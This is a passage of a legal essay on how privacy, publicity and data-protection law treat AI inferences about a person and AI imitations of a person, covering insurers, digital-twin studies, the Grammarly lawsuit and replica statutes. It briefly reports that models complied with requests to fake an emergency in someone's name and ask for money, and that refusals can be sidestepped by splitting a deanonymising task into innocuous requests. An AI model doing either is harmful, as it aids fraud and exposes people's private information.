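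About twenty states now have general privacy statutes, and most let residents opt out of profiling that leads to important decisions about them. Since July 2025 Minnesota has also let its residents question the result, learn the reason for it and, if the data were wrong, have the decision reconsidered. These statutes, including Minnesota's, often exempt insurers. From January 2027 California will require businesses that let software make significant decisions to give notice and explain the results. Those decisions include ones about loans, housing, jobs and health care but not insurance, which was in an earlier draft.

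### A company that acts on its guess

Existing European Union law covers nearly every step when the life insurer infers Dana's illness from her posts and raises her premium. The inference is personal data about her health, so the insurer needs her explicit consent or a specific legal exception. If its staff mostly follow the model's score, she is also entitled to an explanation and a human review. The insurer should have told her where it obtained her data, usually within a month, and it could hardly claim that contacting its own customer was too difficult.

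The insurer's best defence would be an exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". Dana published her symptoms, but not a diagnosis. In 2024 the Court left it to the Austrian judges to decide whether Max Schrems had made his sexual orientation public by mentioning it at a panel discussion. It held that even if he had, this would not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation for advertising. Research on what people expect also favours Dana. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did little better than chance. It is hard to argue that someone deliberately published a conclusion that most people would not have expected a model to draw.

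In the United States, the answer depends on where Dana lives. Many of the new privacy statutes would not apply to the insurer. A 2021 Colorado law comes closer by forbidding insurers from using outside data, including social media habits, in ways that unfairly discriminate on grounds such as disability. But it allows differences in treatment that reasonably reflect the insurer's risk, and treatment based on an accurate guess about a serious illness might qualify.

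### A company that keeps its guess to itself

Suppose an advertising firm infers Dana's illness, stores it beside her name and never uses it. European law still applies, because storing data is a form of processing, and she could ask for a copy and have the entry erased. Compensation is less certain, because the Court held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle a person to it. In that case, Austria's postal service had used statistics to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour. One man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a party he disliked, although it had not passed the data to anyone. He had to prove actual harm, though it did not need to be serious.

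A Californian could ask the firm for the inference, and a resident of Washington might be able to sue. In most other states, Dana would have little chance of doing either. Even if a statute gave her a claim for damages, a federal court would probably dismiss it because nobody outside the firm had seen the entry. The right to reasonable inferences might not help her, because it mainly covers inferences that companies intend to use.

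In both places she would have to guess which firm to ask. If a model makes the inference while choosing an advertisement and no one saves it, the firm may have nothing to show her.

### A neighbour with a chatbot

Existing law barely covers the last case, in which a neighbour recognizes Dana from her posts, pastes them into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with her. The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so it gives her no rights against the neighbour. American privacy statutes regulate businesses, and a law against asking the question would face the free speech objection.

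The exemption no longer applies if the neighbour publishes the answer. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden who had written on a web page that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. The Court held that the exemption does not cover a page open to everyone, and that the mention of the injury was health data.

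The GDPR does apply to companies that supply the means for personal activities, so a regulator could try to make the chatbot company refuse such questions. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop people from unmasking accounts, because a user can split the job into harmless-looking requests to summarize, search and rank. Refusals would also affect a sister who pastes in the same posts because she is worried about Dana. Dana could not easily find out that anyone had asked, because the conversation would be in the neighbour's account and the neighbour has a right to privacy too.

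If the neighbour tells Dana's manager at the hospital what the chatbot guessed, the law restricts only the manager. American disability law bars an employer from firing her because of an impairment it believes she has, even if the guess is wrong.

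## Whether the law reaches an imitation of a person

Dana's former partner can give a chatbot his folder of her emails and tell it to answer as Dana. The result might sound enough like her to fool her friends. Somebody might also trust it to predict what she thinks, and treat her accordingly. Researchers have tested both abilities, with quite different results. Legislators have concentrated on realistic copies of faces and voices, but this kind of imitation uses only her writing.

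### Predicting what a person would answer

The most quoted evidence that a model can stand in for a particular person is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running poll on subjects such as work, religion and politics, then and again two weeks later. The researchers then gave a model one person's transcript and asked it to answer the survey as that person.

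The first version of the study reported a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85. This is easy to mistake for 85 per cent of answers right, but it is a ratio:

normalized accuracy = the model's agreement with the person ÷ the person's agreement with their own later answers

The models gave the same answer as the person 68.85 per cent of the time, and people repeated their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, a reasonable adjustment because no model can predict when people will change their minds or tick a different box. A revised version from November 2026 uses a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. When given both the interview and the person's answers to other surveys, the model matched people's answers 72.8 per cent of the time, and people matched their own 79.5 per cent of the time, a ratio of about 0.92.

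But a model given only demographic facts about each person still matched their answers 60.4 per cent of the time, or about 0.76 after the same adjustment. Most of the score therefore does not depend on the interview. If 80 per cent of people answer yes to some question, and people repeat their own answers 90 per cent of the time, a program that always answers yes has a normalized accuracy of 0.89 without any information about the individuals.

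*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, tested twins built from more than 500 answers per person, whose answers correlated only weakly (0.20) with those of the real people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and models given no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation is a stricter test because Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question, so it measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Park and colleagues' first version had calculated it across questions for each person, and a model can do well on that by predicting which questions most people answer highly.

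Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, took this further by splitting every answer into parts:

answer = the average answer to that question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view on that question + noise

In one dataset, the same people had answered the same questions twice, which made it possible to separate stable differences between people from noise. About 61 per cent of the variation around the average answers was stable. Nearly all of that concerned particular questions, such as whether Dana would lend her brother money, rather than general habits such as giving high ratings. The models recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. In all four datasets studied, predicting the average human answer for everybody was more accurate than using the model's attempt to tell people apart.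 Training models further on human answers made them worse at telling people apart.

Park and colleagues' revised results are more favourable to twins. Given people's interviews and surveys, the model agreed with the actual person 73 per cent of the time and with a simulation that knew nothing about the person 64 per cent of the time, so it was using what people had told it. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten. In five economic games, where people had to choose what to do with money, the model predicted choices no better than the group average did. Most likely, a good model can work out attitudes related to what a person has discussed at length, and otherwise predicts what most people would do.

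Nobody has interviewed Dana for two hours. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that both the interview method and the 500-question method need data that researchers collected to build twins. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested something closer to her situation. They gave models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as the writer. The models did not consistently guess better with the posts than without them, and they did worst with people whose personalities were far from average. The models were old, and newer ones may do better. On present evidence, though, an insurer that asks a model of Dana how she would react to a higher premium will mostly learn how people like her react, and may wrongly think it has learned something about her.

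### Passing for a person in conversation

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell somebody they knew from a model imitating that person. In three-minute text chats, the 114 participants mistook the best imitation for the real person 44 per cent of the time and recognized the real person only 71 per cent of the time. The researchers made the imitation by training a small open model on the person's message history, which cost less than $5 in computing, and adding a store of memories. Leading commercial models that had only sample messages and the memories did worse, partly because their messages were too enthusiastic. Every model tested complied with a request to invent an emergency in the person's name and ask for money.

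Imitations of a person fool strangers more easily than friends. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to imitate that person. Seven friends ranked the volunteer's real answers as the most plausible, but five strangers who had read a short profile preferred some of the model's answers to the real ones. A hospital manager who has met Dana twice is more like those strangers than those friends, and so would probably be easier to fool.

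*Who are you?* tested a clone of its own lead author that drew on 434,085 messages, 39 per cent of them written by him. In a three-way chat, a friend talked to the real person and an impersonator and had to pick the real one. Friends chose the author over his clone in 13 of 20 rounds. When the clone competed against another friend pretending to be him, they chose the clone in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. In earlier games with no AI, players picked the real friend over a human impersonator in 17 of 30 rounds, so a text chat is weak proof of identity even without AI. With AI, an impersonator no longer has to be a friend and can hold any number of conversations at once.

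### Real writers' names in Grammarly

The best-known legal dispute over an imitation in text concerns Grammarly, a program that corrects people's writing. In August 2025 it added Expert Review, a feature for subscribers paying $12 a month. According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* (2026), a user who uploaded a draft might read that the program was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", above a description of her career as an investigative journalist. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared beside the text under her name. Other users got advice under the names of the novelist Stephen King or the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. The company had not asked any of them for permission, and Angwin found out from another journalist's article.

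Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in federal court in New York on March 11, 2026, on behalf of everybody whose name it had used without consent. She relies on California's right of publicity, on New York's statute against using a person's name for trade without written consent, and on unjust enrichment, a claim for money that a defendant ought not to keep. Her complaint concerns both income and the words attributed to her. Grammarly inferred from her published work what advice she would give, and she may disagree with it. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* gives an example in which the program, under her name, suggested adding an anecdote about a fictional person. Angwin said that following such advice could end a journalist's career.

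The company publicly defended itself by saying that it referred to these experts because their published works are publicly available, and only for educational purposes, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting in The Human2AI's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the company has withdrawn the feature. Its chief executive called the claims "without merit", according to AllMind's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit Over Its AI ‘Expert Review’*. The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. Law360's page tracking it, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), lists the filing but no ruling.

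Public availability is a weak defense. It might matter if Angwin were suing over copying of her articles, but the lawyer Nicholas Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that copyright is a separate issue from the right of publicity, which concerns the use of someone's identity. Grammarly's description of each suggestion as "inspired" by the expert helps it a little more, since a careful user would realize that Angwin had not read the draft. But the New York statute does not require anyone to have been deceived. The company's best argument is probably freedom of speech. A textbook can discuss Stephen King's views on adverbs, and New York courts have long exempted matters of public interest from the statute. A textbook that printed invented advice under King's name would be much harder to defend, and that is closer to what Angwin describes.

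Her case depends on her name, though. If Grammarly had built the same adviser from the same articles and called it "an investigative journalist", it would have imitated her judgment just as closely, but the New York statute would probably not protect her.

Voices have better legal protection. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that they say cloned their voices from recordings and sold the clones to its customers. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) let the claims under the New York statute go ahead, but part of the copyright case failed because the clones were new recordings that mimicked the originals without reproducing them, according to Loeb & Loeb (2025). The judge rejected Lovo's argument that New York's newer rules on digital replicas of the dead implied that living people had no such protection. Lovo sold the voices under invented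 names, so a recognizable voice can support a claim without a name, though no court has said the same of a recognizable way of thinking.

### What the digital replica laws cover

Since 2020 several legislatures have written rules for digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a voice or likeness.

| Law | Status | What it covers | Limited to commercial use? |
|---|---|---|---|
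| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Voice (real or simulated), photograph and likeness; names in advertising | Not for voice and likeness |
| New York, Civil Rights Law | Rules for the living date from 1903; rules for the dead in force since 2021 and amended in December 2025 | Name, picture, likeness and voice of the living; replicas of dead performers | Mostly |
| California, two acts of 2024 | In force since January 2025 | Contracts that let a company replace a performer with a replica; replicas of dead personalities in films and recordings | Mostly |
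| NO FAKES Act (US Congress) | A bill, reintroduced in April 2025 | Voice and visual likeness of anyone | No |
| Denmark, copyright amendment | Government proposal of 2025, with a planned start in March 2026 | Realistic imitations of anyone's appearance or voice | No |

Tennessee went furthest. Its older statute mainly covered advertising, but the ELVIS Act lets people sue anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorized copy of their voice or likeness available to the public, whatever the reason. They can also sue a company that distributes software whose main purpose is to produce such copies. The act defines a voice as a sound that people can identify as a particular individual's, so it covers a simulated voice but not a written message.

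California's acts are narrower and do little for a living person who isn't a performer, such as a nurse. Under one, a studio cannot rely on a vaguely worded contract clause to replace an actor with a replica if the actor negotiated without a lawyer or union. The other lets the heirs of a dead celebrity claim at least $10,000 from anyone who puts an unauthorized replica in a film or recording.

The NO FAKES Act would cover her. It would give every American a right over realistic replicas of their voice and visual likeness, and require platforms to remove unauthorized ones after a complaint. It also partly addresses Rothman's objection that people can sign away what they own, because a living person could license the right for a limited period but not sell it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. The Authors Guild supports it but has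 asked Congress to add express protection for authors' names, because the bill as drafted would not have stopped Expert Review, which did not copy anyone's face or voice.

Denmark's proposal has a similar limit. It would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice, so it would not cover a page of text in Dana's style. The proposal makes exceptions for parody and satire, and its protection would last until 50 years after death.

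There are good reasons for the law to stop at the voice and the face. A jury can listen to two recordings and decide whether they sound like the same person, but it would struggle to judge whether a chatbot thinks like Dana. The experiments suggest that most of the chatbot's answers would match what most people would say. Parker's worry in the Roberson case, that a right against portraits would grow into a right against descriptions, is much more serious here. Novelists, biographers and comedians all make up what real people would say, and a general right over someone's opinions or manner would let politicians use the law to suppress satire. These reasons support the narrower ban described earlier, on imitations presented as the real person, but they are not a good argument for having no rule.

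### Chatbots of the dead

A former boyfriend murdered Jennifer Crecente in 2006. In October 2024 her father, Drew, discovered that somebody had put a chatbot of her on Character.AI, a site where users make characters to talk to. It used her name and school yearbook photograph. After he complained, the company removed the chatbot for breaking its rules, so no court had to decide whether he had a right to have it removed.

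He might not have had a legal claim. American rights of publicity often continue after death, for 70 years in California and 40 in New York, but they mostly protect identities with commercial value, which heirs can license. Jennifer Crecente was a teenager whom few people outside her home town knew. In the United States and England nobody can sue for defamation of the dead, and the GDPR leaves the protection of dead people's data to national law. Expert Review also gave advice in the name of Carl Sagan, the astronomer, who died in 1996. New York's rules for the dead cover only people who died after the rules took effect in 2021, so estates like Sagan's may have weaker claims than Angwin, even though the feature treated the living and the dead alike.

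The American law professor Mark Bartholomew has argued for a "right to be left dead." He objects that the law treats a dead celebrity's identity mainly as an asset for the heirs, when the stronger reasons for restricting its use concern dignity. People may care about not becoming puppets after death, much as they care what happens to their bodies. Such a right would protect Jennifer Crecente as well as a film star, and relatives could not simply sell it.

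Mourners disagree about what the dead would have wanted. In 2020 a Canadian, Joshua Barbeau, used old messages from his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, to make a text chatbot of her. He found that it helped him grieve. Crecente never asked for the chatbot of his daughter and was appalled by it. A ban on all unauthorized imitations of the dead would cover both chatbots, because Barbeau's fiancée had no chance to consent either. A rule against publishing such a chatbot, or against making money from it, would have protected Crecente's daughter without affecting Barbeau. People could also record a refusal before they die, as some do for organ donation, though most would not think of it.

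### England and Germany

English law gives nobody, living or dead, a general right to control the use of their name, image or personality, so claimants have to rely on some other legal wrong. In 1931 an amateur golfer, Cyril Tolley, won a libel case over a chocolate advertisement that used a caricature of him, because people might think he had taken money and given up his amateur status. The singer Rihanna stopped Topshop from selling a T-shirt with her photograph on it, but only because her fans were likely to think she had approved it. Her claim, known as passing off, requires that the defendant exploit the claimant's reputation with customers. Angwin might be able to show this in England, but Dana could not, because nobody buys anything on the strength of her name.

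English courts protect private information, so Dana could probably stop a newspaper from publishing a chatbot's conversation about her infusions. English data protection law also remains close to the GDPR. The British government asked in a consultation that opened in December 2024 whether the country should have a personality right.

German law already protects people against some imitations through the general right of personality, which the constitutional court relied on in the census case. In 1973 the same court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a magazine printed an interview with her that it had made up. Fifty years later another German magazine, *Die Aktuelle*, advertised an interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher, who has not spoken in public since a skiing accident in 2013. A chatbot had written his answers. His family reportedly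 obtained €200,000 in compensation. German law needed no new right to deal with this text-only imitation, because judges had long treated attributing invented words to a person as a wrong in itself. That rule would not help someone whose AI clone never publishes anything.

### A chatbot of Dana made only of text

Dana's prospects depend mostly on what her former partner does with the clone. If he keeps it to himself, the law hardly restricts him. He has not copied her voice or face, he sells nothing, and the GDPR does not cover purely personal activities. Nobody else sees what the clone says, so defamation law does not apply. Her best claim may be copyright, since she wrote the emails and he has copied them, but copyright protects her sentences, not her personality. An American court might also call his private copying fair use. Many people will think this result is right, even if unpleasant,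 because the closest comparison is a man rereading old letters and imagining the replies.

If the clone writes to her friends as Dana, existing law protects her much better. Since 2011 California has made it a crime to impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, and the victim can sue. The statute does not require a voice or a picture. If the clone "confesses" to stealing drugs from the hospital, her friends would have good reason to believe it, and Dana could sue the partner for defamation, as Pavesich did over the insurance advertisement. The tort of appropriation may help too, because in the Restatement's version the defendant's benefit need not be commercial, although New York's statute covers only uses for advertising or trade. But if the clone only makes her seem cold or silly, defamation law would probably not apply, and under the California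 statute she would have to show an intention to harm.

If he instead publishes the clone on a chatbot site under her name, labelled as an AI, he would lose the exemption for personal activities in Europe, as Lindqvist did. The clone's answers about Dana would probably be personal data, so she could ask the site to delete it. This would be far easier than removing her phone number from a general model, because the clone is either a set of instructions and stored emails or a small model with no other purpose, and the company can delete all of it without losing anything else. The GDPR therefore fills much of the gap for living people, even though it doesn't mention personas, and it applies whether or not the clone has a voice.

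It does not fill the whole gap. The partner could claim the exceptions that European countries make for art and journalism, and a satirical clone of a hospital's director ought to qualify. A regulator also has to act on the complaint, and Holmen's experience suggests that this can take a long time.

In most American states, the law is weakest against an honestly labelled clone on a free page. The replica statutes do not cover text, nobody has used her name to sell anything, and users who know they are talking to a machine may not take its statements for fact. If the site charges for conversations or advertises the clone, her position resembles Angwin's. A ruling for Angwin would then help her even though she isn't famous, because the New York statute protects any living person. She could still do little about a company that modelled her reactions privately and never used her name in public.
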